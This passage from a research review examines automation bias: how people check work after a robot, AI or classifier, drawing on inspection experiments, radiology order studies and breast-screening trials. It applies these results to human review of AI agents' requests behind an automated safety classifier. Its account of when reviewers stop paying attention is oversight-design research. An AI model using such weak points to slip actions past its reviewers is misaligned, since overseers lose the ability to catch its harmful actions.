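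An earlier Berlin study, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), gave more direct evidence that people can look at information without taking it in. Engineering students ran a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. For 42 of them, a computer aid diagnosed each fault, and they could verify the diagnosis by opening the relevant readings. After a run of correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Eighteen of the 42 accepted it, although 11 of those 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Of the 14 students who worked without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

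Students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading when the readings contradicted the aid, while those who accepted the wrong diagnosis kept to their normal pace. Someone can therefore find signs of inattention in a log, but only if they already know which case was wrong and can check whether the reviewer slowed down.

In a second experiment with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation right after the wrong diagnosis and asked what the students had just seen. Eleven had accepted the diagnosis. Six of them had skipped some of the necessary readings. The other five had opened them all, but four of those five could not correctly report what the readings showed. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but the actual flow had been much lower. Only one student had noticed the contradiction and followed the aid anyway.

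Four people are too few to tell how common this is, and skipping checks was at least as common. But the memory test supports the explanation for the circuit boards, and it suggests that judging reviewers by their activity could miss inattention. A rule that makes people open the details of every request before approving it would stop the skipping, but it might not make them pay more attention.

### How far to trust the result

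The circuit-board experiment was large enough to detect only big differences between groups. This weakens the finding of equal effort in particular, because the experiment could have missed a modest drop in search time. The reported p-value for the difference in defects found, 0.029, comes from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give roughly 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The one-sided test is defensible because the researchers had predicted that people would perform worse when they inspected boards after the robot, but the evidence is weak.

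The findings also come from just five defects in one block, after about an hour in which the robot's marks were all correct. The experiment can't show how attention would change once people learned that the robot makes mistakes. Results varied more among students working after the robot than among the others (standard deviations of 1.59 and 0.92 defects), so the average probably combines some students who stayed alert with others who missed most of the five.

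The explanation is uncertain too. The researchers set out to study social loafing, but the two groups also differed in how often they had a defect to find. Students working alone had defects to find on 21 of the 80 boards in each block. Students working after the robot had no unmarked defects to find on the first 240 boards, and then five on the last 80. That rarity could have led them to miss more even if they were just as motivated. The distinction matters less to someone designing a filter, because with a good filter, reviewers both share the checking and have few errors left to find.

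The experiment also did not test the reverse order, in which people inspect the boards first, knowing that the robot will check them afterwards.

### When both checkers are human

In a study by Cymek and Manzey (2022), participants checked the quality of chemicals, either alone or paired with another person, while doing two other tasks. Cymek (2024) reports in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* that people who checked second and could see the verdicts of a highly reliable first checker made far fewer checks and missed more defects than people working alone. They didn't put the saved effort into the task that only they were responsible for. When the first checker's verdicts were hidden, the second checkers worked as hard as anyone else.

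Cymek then made the same comparison using a single task, with a design close to that of the circuit-board study. Participants searched grainy images, made to resemble mammograms, for the letter E among decoy Fs. In the version with visible verdicts, the 57 participants worked alone, as the first checker, or as the second. Those working second saw the marks of an invented partner, who found every target in the first three blocks and then missed all nine in the fourth.

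This follow-up did not reproduce the loss. In the fourth block, second inspectors found an average of 3.05 of the nine targets and people working alone found 3.21, a difference that chance could easily explain. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds per image, compared with 7.6 for people working alone and 8.9 for first inspectors. Only the difference between first and second inspectors was statistically significant. Second inspectors also raised only 0.4 false alarms on average over the whole session, compared with 1.6 for people working alone.

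The results may differ because the partners failed in different ways. Panda still marked 19 of 24 defects, so its lapse was hard to notice. When Cymek's invented partner stopped marking altogether, the second inspectors searched slightly more of each image, probably because they had noticed. If so, people may compensate for a first check that has obviously broken down but not notice when one misses a few cases. The results may also differ because Panda was a robot and Cymek's partner was supposedly a person. Cymek's test was also too small to rule out a moderate loss.

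Cymek's results are more encouraging about adding a second check after a person's inspection. Participants who knew that somebody would repeat their inspection did not search less or find fewer targets than people working alone, whether or not the second inspector could see their marks. When their marks were visible, they spent slightly longer on each image, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. An automated second check might not have the same effect, because people may mind less if a program finds their mistakes than if a colleague does.

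With hidden verdicts, two inspectors together also found more of the targets (71%) than a single inspector did (40%). Two people working independently at the single inspector's rate would have found about 64%, so knowing that someone else would do the same task did not reduce the share of targets these pairs found.

### Whether a better first check makes a worse second one

A more reliable first check leaves fewer errors for the second checker to find, and so less reason to look for them. Cymek describes a 1997 experiment by Conte and Jacobs in which people reviewed a document after someone else had reviewed it. The second reviewers spent less time and missed more errors when the first reviewer was highly reliable, but not when the first reviewer was less reliable.

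Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, puts this trade-off into a mathematical model. A reviewer must accept or reject a job candidate who is either good or bad. A machine supplies a signal $s$ between 0 and 1, and a number $a$ sets its precision: at $a=1$ the signal is worthless, and as $a$ grows it approaches certainty. If good and bad candidates are equally common, the chance that the candidate is good, given the signal, is

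$$P(\text{good}\mid s)=\frac{s^{a-1}}{s^{a-1}+(1-s)^{a-1}}.$$

In the model, a correct decision is worth 1. The reviewer can either follow the machine or investigate at a cost $C$, and investigating always reveals the truth. The reviewer investigates only when the machine leaves enough doubt, meaning that the probability of a fault, given the machine's result, lies between $C$ and $1-C$. A more precise machine pushes this probability towards 0 or 1, so the reviewer investigates less often.

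Improving a mediocre machine can raise the joint error rate of machine and reviewer before lowering it. Suppose investigating a candidate takes effort worth a tenth of the value of a correct decision. With a machine that is right 75% of the time on its own ($a=2$), the reviewer investigates 80% of candidates and the joint error rate is 1%. With a machine that is right 87.5% of the time ($a=3$), the reviewer investigates only 41% and the joint error rate rises to 1.6%. With a machine that is right 97% of the time ($a=5$), the joint error rate falls to 0.7%.

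Investigating less is rational for the reviewer in this model, who gains more from the saved effort than they lose from the extra mistakes. This becomes a problem when an organisation loses more from a mistake than the reviewer does, as it easily could with an irreversible action. The result depends heavily on the assumption that investigation always reveals the truth. If the reviewer's judgement is worse than the machine's, investigating less can improve the decisions.

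Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 applications for a job that required mathematical ability. The right answers came from the candidates' scores on an international skills test. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned each recruiter either no AI or an AI at one of three quality levels, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. The recruiters practised with feedback before judging the 32 applications that counted.

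| AI support | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of the recruiters | Recommendations followed | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | – | 20 |
| Weaker | 75% | 75% | 53% | 30 |
| Stronger | 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Perfect | 100% | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the stronger one. Recruiters with the stronger AI took about as long as those with no AI, so the difference arose because the weaker AI increased the time people spent, not because the stronger one reduced it. The number of clicks, Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort, hardly differed between the groups.

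The evidence on accuracy is weaker. Recruiters with the weaker AI made 75% of their decisions correctly and those with the stronger AI 74%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Recruiters with the weaker AI did better only on a ten-point score that also took their confidence into account, and there the p-value was between 0.05 and 0.06 or just at the threshold, depending on the adjustments. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that this difference would replicate, but thinks the difference in time is more likely to.

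Collins also points out that recruiters would have scored 85% if they had followed the stronger AI every time. They actually scored 11 percentage points lower because they overruled it too often or in the wrong cases. Even the recruiters with a perfect AI, who knew that it was almost never wrong, rejected about 15% of its recommendations. Inattention can't explain those errors, since a recruiter who accepted every recommendation without reading it would have done better.

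The recruiter study therefore supports one half of the theory, that people spend less time checking a machine they believe to be more accurate. It gives little support to the other half, that a better machine produces worse decisions overall. In a filter, raising the machine's catch rate from 75% to 85% cuts its misses from 25% to 15%. For the machine and reviewer together to miss more errors than before, the reviewer's own miss rate would have to rise by more than two thirds, for example from 30% to over 50%. The circuit-board study found a larger rise than that, but it compared having a robot with having none, so it doesn't show what a ten-point improvement in a robot's catch rate would do.

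### When people keep checking

A 1993 review by Karau and Williams, which Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch summarise, found that social loafing is more likely when nobody can evaluate people's individual contributions, when the task seems to have little value, when their co-worker performs well, and when their work duplicates someone else's. A good automated filter creates the last two conditions by design, so the easiest condition to change is whether someone can evaluate each reviewer's work.

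In Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants monitored an automated process alone or in pairs, and the kind of evaluation they expected made a large difference. When pairs expected only their joint performance to be evaluated, they checked less. Each member found 25% fewer failures than a person working alone, and the two together did no better than one person. When participants expected individual feedback after the session, they checked as much as people working alone, and the pairs did better than one person. The partners worked at the same time rather than one after the other, so the result may not fully apply to a person reviewing a machine's output.

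People don't loaf in every task they share with a robot. In a 2020 study by Onnasch and Panayotidis, people worked alone, with another person or with a robot to fill gift bags with cotton balls. They filled as many bags and made as few mistakes in all three cases, although those paired with the robot tended to report less effort. Anyone could count the filled bags, whereas a defect that an inspector misses leaves no visible sign.

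Workload may also matter. Second checkers cut their effort sharply in an experiment where they had other tasks, and much less in one where inspection was their only task. Cymek suggests that the extra workload encouraged them to rely on their partner, but the experiments differed in other ways. A developer who answers permission prompts in the middle of other work is more like the checkers with other tasks. In interviews, nurses who double-check medicine doses also cited time pressure as a reason for neglecting the second check.

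Seeing the machine fail seems to help most. In the second life-support experiment, the aid gave half of the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Only 2 of these 44 students accepted another wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen the aid fail before. Their trust in the aid recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, but they kept checking almost everything. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2013), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, link over-reliance to long periods without a failure. Manzey and colleagues found no clear difference between students who had seen five correct diagnoses and those who had seen 20, but there were so few errors that they could have missed a difference.

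Giving the second checker a different job would remove the duplication. Panda and the students looked for the same scratches and cracks, so the students could reasonably feel that the robot had already done the work. A permission prompt could avoid this by having the user clarify only what they had meant, which the classifier can't determine. None of these experiments tested whether people would also read such a prompt more carefully.

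## Reading X-rays before or after seeing the AI's answer

In the circuit-board experiment, students working after the robot always saw its marks before giving their own answer. Radiology software can show the AI's answer together with the X-ray, or hide it until the radiologist has recorded their own. A few experiments with practising radiologists have compared the two approaches, and they provide some of the most direct evidence on whether order changes people's judgement.

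The radiologist makes the final decision whether the AI's answer comes before or after their own reading, so this choice differs somewhat from the one between a filter and a backstop. An AI answer shown second affects the result only if the radiologist changes their mind, while a backstop blocks the action even if the person disagrees.

### Showing the AI's answer at once or later

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who worked for the pet healthcare company Mars. Each looked at X-rays of 40 dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. An AI gave every finding a confidence score and marked those scoring 60% or more with a red triangle. Eleven radiologists saw the scores and triangles from the start. The other eight went through the whole list first, then pressed a button to reveal the AI's output and could change their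 answers.

The AI was a real system that Mars was considering, and the researchers did not plant its errors. Fogliato and colleagues compared it with the majority view of 10 to 13 radiologists who had labelled the same images earlier. The AI matched that view on 94% of findings, but only about half of the findings it flagged were present.

Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start agreed with it in their final answers on 91% of findings, compared with 89% for those who answered before seeing it. The gap is small mainly because about 93% of the findings were absent and both groups usually said so. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered first.

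The clearest sign of anchoring comes from findings close to the 60% cut-off. A finding that scores 59% should look much like one that scores 60%, but only the one at 60% gets a triangle. Among radiologists who saw the AI from the start, the share reporting a finding rose from 20% just below the cut-off to 48% just above it. Among those who answered first, it rose from 25% to 40%. They had made nearly all their decisions before seeing any triangles, so most of their rise probably reflects what was on the X-rays. The other group's rise was 13 points larger, and that difference is a better estimate of the triangle's effect than the group's full 28-point rise.

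People who answered before seeing the AI's answer rarely changed theirs. They revised 70 of 10,560 answers, and those 70 were about 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI. In 47 of the 70 cases, they added a finding that the AI had flagged.

Seeing the AI's answer sooner improved accuracy when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong, so overall accuracy was almost the same (91% and 90%). Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, but individuals took anywhere from about one minute to more than six, so the study could easily have missed a modest delay from answering first.

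The effect was also weaker for findings that needed immediate care. The two groups reported 67% and 65% of these when they were flagged, compared with 76% and 65% of the other flagged findings. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people put more effort into the critical findings. They made this comparison only after seeing the main results, so it needs repeating. If the pattern also holds for agents' actions, order would matter less for requests that people recognise as dangerous than for those that look routine.

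### Wrong advice before and after a first reading

According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, Pesapane and colleagues (2026) had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms in three rounds at least a month apart. The radiologists read alone, then with an AI, then with an AI that also displayed a heatmap of the areas behind its recommendation. To plant errors, the researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one step on a scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Some recommendations appeared before the radiologist had decided and others afterwards.

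Radiologists followed the altered recommendation in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) when they saw it first, and changed a correct first reading to match it in 61 of 180 (33.9%) when they saw it second. Answering first therefore seemed to offer very little protection, whereas Fogliato's radiologists almost always kept their first answers.

Both studies found slightly more agreement with the AI when its answer came first, so their results on order are more similar than they look. With 180 readings in each order, the true difference in the mammogram study could plausibly be anything from 12 points more agreement when the AI's answer came first to 8 points less. The range is probably wider because the same six people did all the readings.

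The real disagreement is about how often people change their minds.

| | Fogliato and colleagues | Pesapane and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | 19 veterinary radiologists | 6 breast radiologists |
| Task | 33 yes-or-no answers per X-ray | One rating per mammogram |
| AI's errors | Its own | Planted, one step off |
| Gave the AI's wrong answer, AI shown first | 38% | 36% |
| Gave the AI's wrong answer, AI shown second | 34% | 34% |
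| What readers did after seeing the AI second | Revised 5% of conflicting answers | Dropped a correct answer in 34% of altered cases |

The figures for the veterinary radiologists, 38% when they saw the AI's answer from the start and 34% when they answered first, cover only findings that experts seldom dispute. They are close to the mammogram figures but mean something different. The veterinary radiologists who answered first rarely revised anything, so nearly all of their 34% must be mistakes that they made before seeing the AI's answer and that happened to match it. Showing the AI's answer from the start added only about four points, which could be chance. In the mammogram study, the AI-second group included only readings that the radiologist had initially got right, so that 34% is the AI's influence alone. The 36% for AI-first readings may include some ratings that the radiologist would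 have got wrong anyway.

Several differences could explain why the breast radiologists deferred to the AI much more often. Moving a rating by one step is a smaller change than deciding that a finding is absent after all, and it takes less work than going back through a list of 33 findings. The veterinary radiologists also had reason to distrust the triangles, about half of which were wrong, and some complained that the AI made them search for things that weren't there. In the breast study, the planted errors were meant to be plausible and half of the mammograms showed cancer, so a slightly more worrying rating would rarely have seemed absurd.

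Wrong advice influenced radiologists much more in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced ones, the figures were 80% and 20%. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports that false alarms made inexperienced readers of brain scans much more suspicious of healthy blood vessels, while very experienced readers called the same number of these vessels unremarkable with and without the AI.

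Heatmaps made a bigger difference than order in the mammogram study. With them, radiologists followed altered recommendations in 17.8% of AI-first readings and 17.2% of AI-second ones. If the heatmap round always came last, some of the improvement could come from seeing the same mammograms a third time. Still, the safer workflow proposed in AuntMinnieEurope's account starts with an unaided reading, which is odd because the study's figures give more support to showing people why the AI reached its answer.

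### Cancers that the AI didn't mark

These experiments mostly study AI that flags something in the image, but a person who reviews an agent's actions after an automated filter has checked them has to find dangers that the filter didn't flag.

 

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem in *Automation bias in action*. Their ten readers came from Britain's NHS Breast Screening Programme, and half had at least 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms without AI while cameras tracked their eyes, then read the same 60 with a commercial AI six weeks later. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The median reader found 71% of those cancers without the AI and 39% with it.

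Because the same people read the same images both times, the difficulty of the cancers can't explain the drop. People could also usually see these cancers, unlike the commands that both Anthropic's classifier and its testers missed. If reviewers behind a filter went from catching 71% of the dangers that reached them to 39%, they would miss more than twice as many.

The AI round always came second, however, so the readers may have changed for reasons that had little to do with the AI. On 14 mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, they avoided a false alarm 21% of the time alone and 39% of the time with the AI. So they raised fewer alarms both where the AI had missed a cancer and where it had marked something harmless. A general reluctance to raise alarms in the second round would produce both changes, though 32 points is a lot to attribute to general reluctance alone. A comparison group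 that read the images twice without AI would have shown whether the AI made the difference. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* used the same sequence, with the AI-aided reading six weeks after the unaided one, and also found that readers caught fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms.

The AI's low scores may also have reassured readers. It marked any area that scored at least 10 out of 100. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the AI placed three marks, two scoring 35 and one scoring 10. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm on it when they read alone, but only two did with the AI.

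With the AI, readers' eye movements changed much less than the number of cancers they missed. On cancers the AI had missed, readers' eyes settled on 0.44 points per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. On false alarms, each pause lasted 0.54 seconds with the AI and 0.56 without it. Taib describes the change on missed cancers as reduced search effort (Hall, 2026, in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). But a 6% drop in how often their eyes settled can hardly explain why readers caught only slightly more than half as many of these cancers with the AI. As with the circuit boards, some readers may have looked at the right place without noticing the cancer.

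Gommers and colleagues, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), found that radiologists using AI detected cancer more accurately and spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. Focusing this way saves effort when the AI has marked the cancer, but it is dangerous when the cancer is somewhere else. Neither eye-tracking study compared showing the AI's marks before and after a first reading. According to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, Gommers's team is now testing whether the marks should appear at once or only on request.

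The veterinary radiologists showed no such weakness when the AI missed a finding. Among the findings that experts seldom dispute and the AI missed, radiologists who saw its answer from the start missed 27%, and those who answered first missed 25%. The numbers are small enough that a sizeable effect could have gone undetected. The form may also have helped the radiologists remember what to look for, since it listed all 33 findings by name, while mammogram readers have to find suspicious spots unprompted.

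### Committing to an answer first

The argument for having people record a provisional answer before they see the AI's is that the AI can't influence that answer. An organisation can also use the record to see later who changed their mind and whether they should have.

Most of the earlier evidence comes from people without expertise in the task. Fogliato and colleagues report that participants in a study by Buçinca and colleagues relied less on wrong advice when they had to answer first. Green and Chen found slightly better predictions under the same rule, but an earlier, similar experiment by Fogliato found no anchoring and no difference in performance. Buçinca and colleagues also tried other ways of making people think before they saw advice, such as showing it only on request or after a delay. These methods, called cognitive forcing, reduced reliance on the AI and improved decisions, but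 people took longer and became less willing to work with it.

A first answer can be hard to give up, though, and Fogliato and colleagues list several psychological reasons. People don't like to waste effort they have spent, they look for evidence that they were right, and reopening a finished task takes concentration. People who reverse a decision also tend to feel more regret afterwards, even when the reversal improves the outcome.

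The veterinary study gives a rough idea of how much accuracy radiologists lost by keeping their own answers when the AI disagreed. Those who answered before seeing the AI's answer still disagreed with it on 11% of findings at the end. Each answer was yes or no, so exactly one side was right in each disagreement. The AI was right on 94% of all findings and these radiologists on 90%, so the AI must have been right in about two thirds of the disagreements. If they had always deferred to the AI, their accuracy would have risen by four points, at least when measured against the earlier radiologists' majority view.

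The radiologists who answered first may not have given the AI's answers much thought. Many spent little time on its output, and as a group they found it useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% for those who saw it from the start. When radiologists reported a critical finding that the AI hadn't flagged, those who had seen its output from the start wanted a colleague's opinion 22% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had answered first. These figures are uncertain because some participants never asked for a second opinion, but they suggest that seeing the AI's answer early can prompt useful doubt as well as deference.

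People who change their minds after seeing the AI's answer don't always re-examine the image. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists reassessed mammograms with an AI. When they changed a rating, some said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and others said they trusted it more than their own first judgement. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI.

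The objection about stubbornness is much weaker at a gate where either check can block. A disagreement over a diagnosis has to be settled because the diagnosis must be one thing or the other, but a disagreement over an agent's request doesn't. If a person wrongly approves a deletion and the machine blocks it, the deletion stops even if the person never admits the mistake. If the person rightly refuses, a wrong pass from the machine can't change that decision. The drawback is that harmless requests stay blocked when the two disagree, unless someone has the power to release them.

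The radiology studies don't show whether people read X-rays less carefully when they expect help from an AI. The veterinary radiologists who answered first knew that the AI's answer was coming, and no group worked without the AI. Anyone who wants to use a backstop would need to know this, because its value depends on how carefully people make the first decision.

### Time pressure and first impressions

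Someone approving an agent's request is often in a hurry, which could make advice harder to resist. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Each expert judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, judged them again with an AI's estimate on the screen. They had ten seconds per image for half of the images in each round.

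Researchers often measure the influence of advice by how far it moves a person. If $I$ is the person's initial estimate, $A$ the advice and $F$ the final estimate, the weight of the advice is

$$w=\frac{F-I}{A-I}.$$

Someone who starts at 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. That weight is sensible if the advice is independent and about as good as the person's own estimate.

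Using a statistical model based on this idea, Rosbach and colleagues found that the experts gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.41 without a time limit and 0.48 with one, while the weight on their own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. These figures probably overstate the AI's influence, because an expert who made a better estimate the second time would also tend to move towards an accurate AI estimate. But the experts also moved towards the AI's poor estimates, though less strongly.

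The AI made the experts' estimates more accurate on average. With ten seconds per image, the typical error fell from 15.3 percentage points to 12.2. The results were worse for the practical decision of whether a sample contained at least 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. Experts switched to the AI's side of that threshold in 67 of 560 judgements, correcting 29 errors but spoiling 38 correct answers. An approval is also a yes-or-no decision, so advice that improves estimates on average could still lead to more wrong approvals.

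Experts changed a correct answer to a wrong one 19 times with the time limit and 19 times without it, but the time limit made those errors larger, at 27.8 points on average instead of 19.4. Rosbach and colleagues didn't vary the order, and the experts may have forgotten their first estimates, made two weeks earlier. The study therefore can't show whether a fresh first answer would have protected people in a hurry from these errors.

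The shopping experiment in *First Impressions* did vary the order at random, for 278 people. *First Impressions* used a statistical model to estimate that an AI summary moved opinions by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when people read it before the user reviews, and by about 0.4 when they read it afterwards. Most of the effect came from negative summaries, which moved opinions by about 1.5 points when read first, compared with 0.3 for positive ones. If people respond to verdicts on agents' actions in the same way, a warning shown early would sway them far more than an all-clear. That would fit the veterinary study but not the missed cancers, where the harm came from the absence of a warning. However, the shoppers had the reviews in front of them and didn't have to search for a hidden fault.

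Participants were also poor judges of what had influenced them. The AI summary had more influence than the reviews in about 28% of cases, but participants ranked it as more helpful in only 16%. Reviewers are therefore unlikely to report accurately how much the machine's verdict affects them.

### Who gets the credit for looking first

The order also affects how people see the doctor. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* describes two experiments in which people read about medical consultations. Participants were wary of doctors who used AI to help with a diagnosis, unless the doctor had made an independent assessment before looking at the AI's output. Many saw this order as protection against relying too much on the AI. The order had less effect on whether they would follow the doctor's advice.

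Their trust was based on the assumption that the doctor had made an independent assessment. The veterinary radiologists' form had every answer already set to "no", so they could record a provisional judgement that nothing was wrong without clicking anything. A reviewer who must approve or refuse an agent's request before seeing the machine's verdict could satisfy the rule just as easily by approving the request without reading it.

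## Breast screening when AI sorts the images first

The X-ray experiments tested small groups of radiologists on images researchers had picked. Breast screening programmes have since tried AI in screening hundreds of thousands of women. In European programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, because the second finds some cancers the first misses. Radiologists are scarce, so the programmes want to know whether AI can check the exams first and identify which need only one radiologist, or none.

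### One radiologist or two

The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, the commercial program Transpara gave each exam a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of exams expected at each score. One radiologist read the exams that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

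In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, radiologists could see the AI's risk score from the start. Exams scoring 8 or more also came with marks on suspicious areas, but radiologists read the exam once before turning the marks on. If a score was in the top 1%, they were told to recall the woman for more tests unless the AI was obviously wrong.

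MASAI therefore combined the two orders from the X-ray experiments, with the score first and the marks second. A radiologist made the final decision on every exam, so the setup was neither a filter nor an escalation. The same 16 radiologists worked in both groups and rolled a die before each session to choose which group's exams to read, so differences in skill are unlikely to explain the result.

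Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that radiologists found 338 cancers among 53,043 women when they used AI and 262 among 52,872 when they did not. False alarms were almost equal, at 772 with AI and 765 without. The number of readings was 44% lower with AI, at 61,248 compared with 109,692.

### Interval cancers and the 20% margin

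Some small cancers would never have caused harm, so screening can find more cancers without missing fewer harmful ones. The trial's main measure was therefore the number of interval cancers. These are breast cancers that screening didn't find and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or about 82 women compared with 93. They had designed MASAI as a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed beforehand, in this case 20% more interval cancers. The ratio of the rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.88, with a plausible range of 0.65 to 1.18.

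The top of that range is just below 1.20, so the AI group passed. The range also includes 1, so AI may not have reduced interval cancers at all. At the top of the range, the AI group would have about three more interval cancers per 10,000 women, with 44% less reading.

Sensitivity, which is the catch rate for cancer, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. It equals the cancers found at screening divided by those plus the interval cancers:

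$$\frac{338}{338+82}=80.5\%\qquad\frac{262}{262+93}=73.8\%$$

This formula counts every extra cancer found as a success, even one that would never have harmed the woman. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have surfaced within two years. Some would have been found at a later screening, when they were larger, and others might never have caused harm.

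Hernström and colleagues' findings offer some reassurance on this point, because most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones, and the number of low-grade early cancers, which are least likely to become dangerous, did not increase. Better reading can't prevent most interval cancers. In earlier studies that Lång and colleagues cite, only about 20–30% of them showed highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram.

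This trial is still the strongest field evidence that an automated check can come first without making the overall review worse. It randomly assigned real patients to groups and followed them long enough for missed cancers to appear. But all the reading took place at one Swedish centre, with one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists.

### What a radiologist adds to a low score

The trial measured how the software, scores, marks and people performed together, but not how carefully anyone looked at the images. Lång and colleagues' results for the first 80,000 women, about half of them in the AI group, show that the overall result depends little on how carefully radiologists read low-scoring exams.

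| AI score | Radiologists per exam | Women | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 1 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 1 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2 | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

If the radiologists had approved every exam scoring 1 to 7 without opening it, the AI group would have found 238 cancers instead of 244, still well above the 203 in the control group. MASAI could therefore have succeeded even if people had ignored three quarters of the exams. The table also includes only cancers that screening found, so we can't tell from it how many more a more careful reader would have caught.

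Radiologists still used their own judgement on the exams the AI rated most suspicious. They recalled 189 women from the 490 exams in the top 1%, and 136 of those women had cancer. Recalling all 490 would have added at least 300 recalls, most of them probably false alarms.

Performance showed no sign of slipping as radiologists got used to the AI. Screening with the AI found 20% more cancers than screening without it in the first 80,000 women, and 29% more in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest the increase could reflect learning and growing trust, but it could also be chance, and the trial enrolled women for only 20 months. Lång and colleagues warn that over-reliance could develop later, particularly if radiologists conclude from studies like theirs that the AI is safe.

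### Leaving low-risk exams unread

A trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested a strategy in which AI classed exams scoring 1 to 7, about 70% of the total, as normal without a radiologist. The rest were escalated to two radiologists, who read them with AI support (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026).

Under this strategy, radiologists read about a third of the exams and found 15% more cancers than under ordinary double reading, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women under the strategy and 6.3 under double reading. That is about 31 extra cancers among the 31,301 women. Recalls also rose by nearly 15%, so more healthy women had further tests.

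No woman in the trial depended on the AI alone. Every exam went through both strategies, according to *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*, a page from ScreenPoint Medical, the company that makes Transpara. Radiologists therefore also read the low-scoring exams in the ordinary way, so the researchers could count cancers that the AI would have missed and radiologists caught, but not those that both missed.

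Escalation seems to do little harm here because few of the cancers found had low scores. In the first part of MASAI, 2.5% of them scored 1 to 7, whereas Anthropic's classifier passed 11% of the dangerous commands in its tester study. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since MASAI's leaves out cancers that nobody found. But the harm from letting a machine's pass be final depends mostly on the share of bad cases it passes, so a good result in breast screening doesn't carry over to a machine that misses more.

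### A safety net after the radiologist's decision

PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women at 12 screening sites, shows what radiologists do when an AI alert arrives after they have decided. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) report the study in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The software came from the Berlin company Vara, which contributed to the study. One model tagged more than half of the exams as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist before anyone read them. A second model picked out the most suspicious 1.5% of exams but showed nothing until the radiologist had recorded a negative reading. An alert then marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist had to keep or change the decision.

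Vara calls these alerts a "safety net". They are close to a backstop, except that a radiologist can dismiss them. In the AI group of 260,739 women, 3,959 exams met the threshold for an alert. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts, because an alert appeared only if they had called the exam unsuspicious. They changed their minds after 1,077 of the alerts (48%), which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses.

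The veterinary radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's output revised only about 5% of the answers that conflicted with it. The breast-screening alerts may have been more persuasive because they were rare, pointed to a place in the image and required a response. They were also worth taking seriously, because about 1 in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with about 1 in 155 women in the AI group overall who had a cancer found. It will take years of follow-up to learn how many of the 1,156 dismissed alerts were right.

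Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. This claim is probably too strong, since each exam had two readers and the other reader might have flagged some of them.

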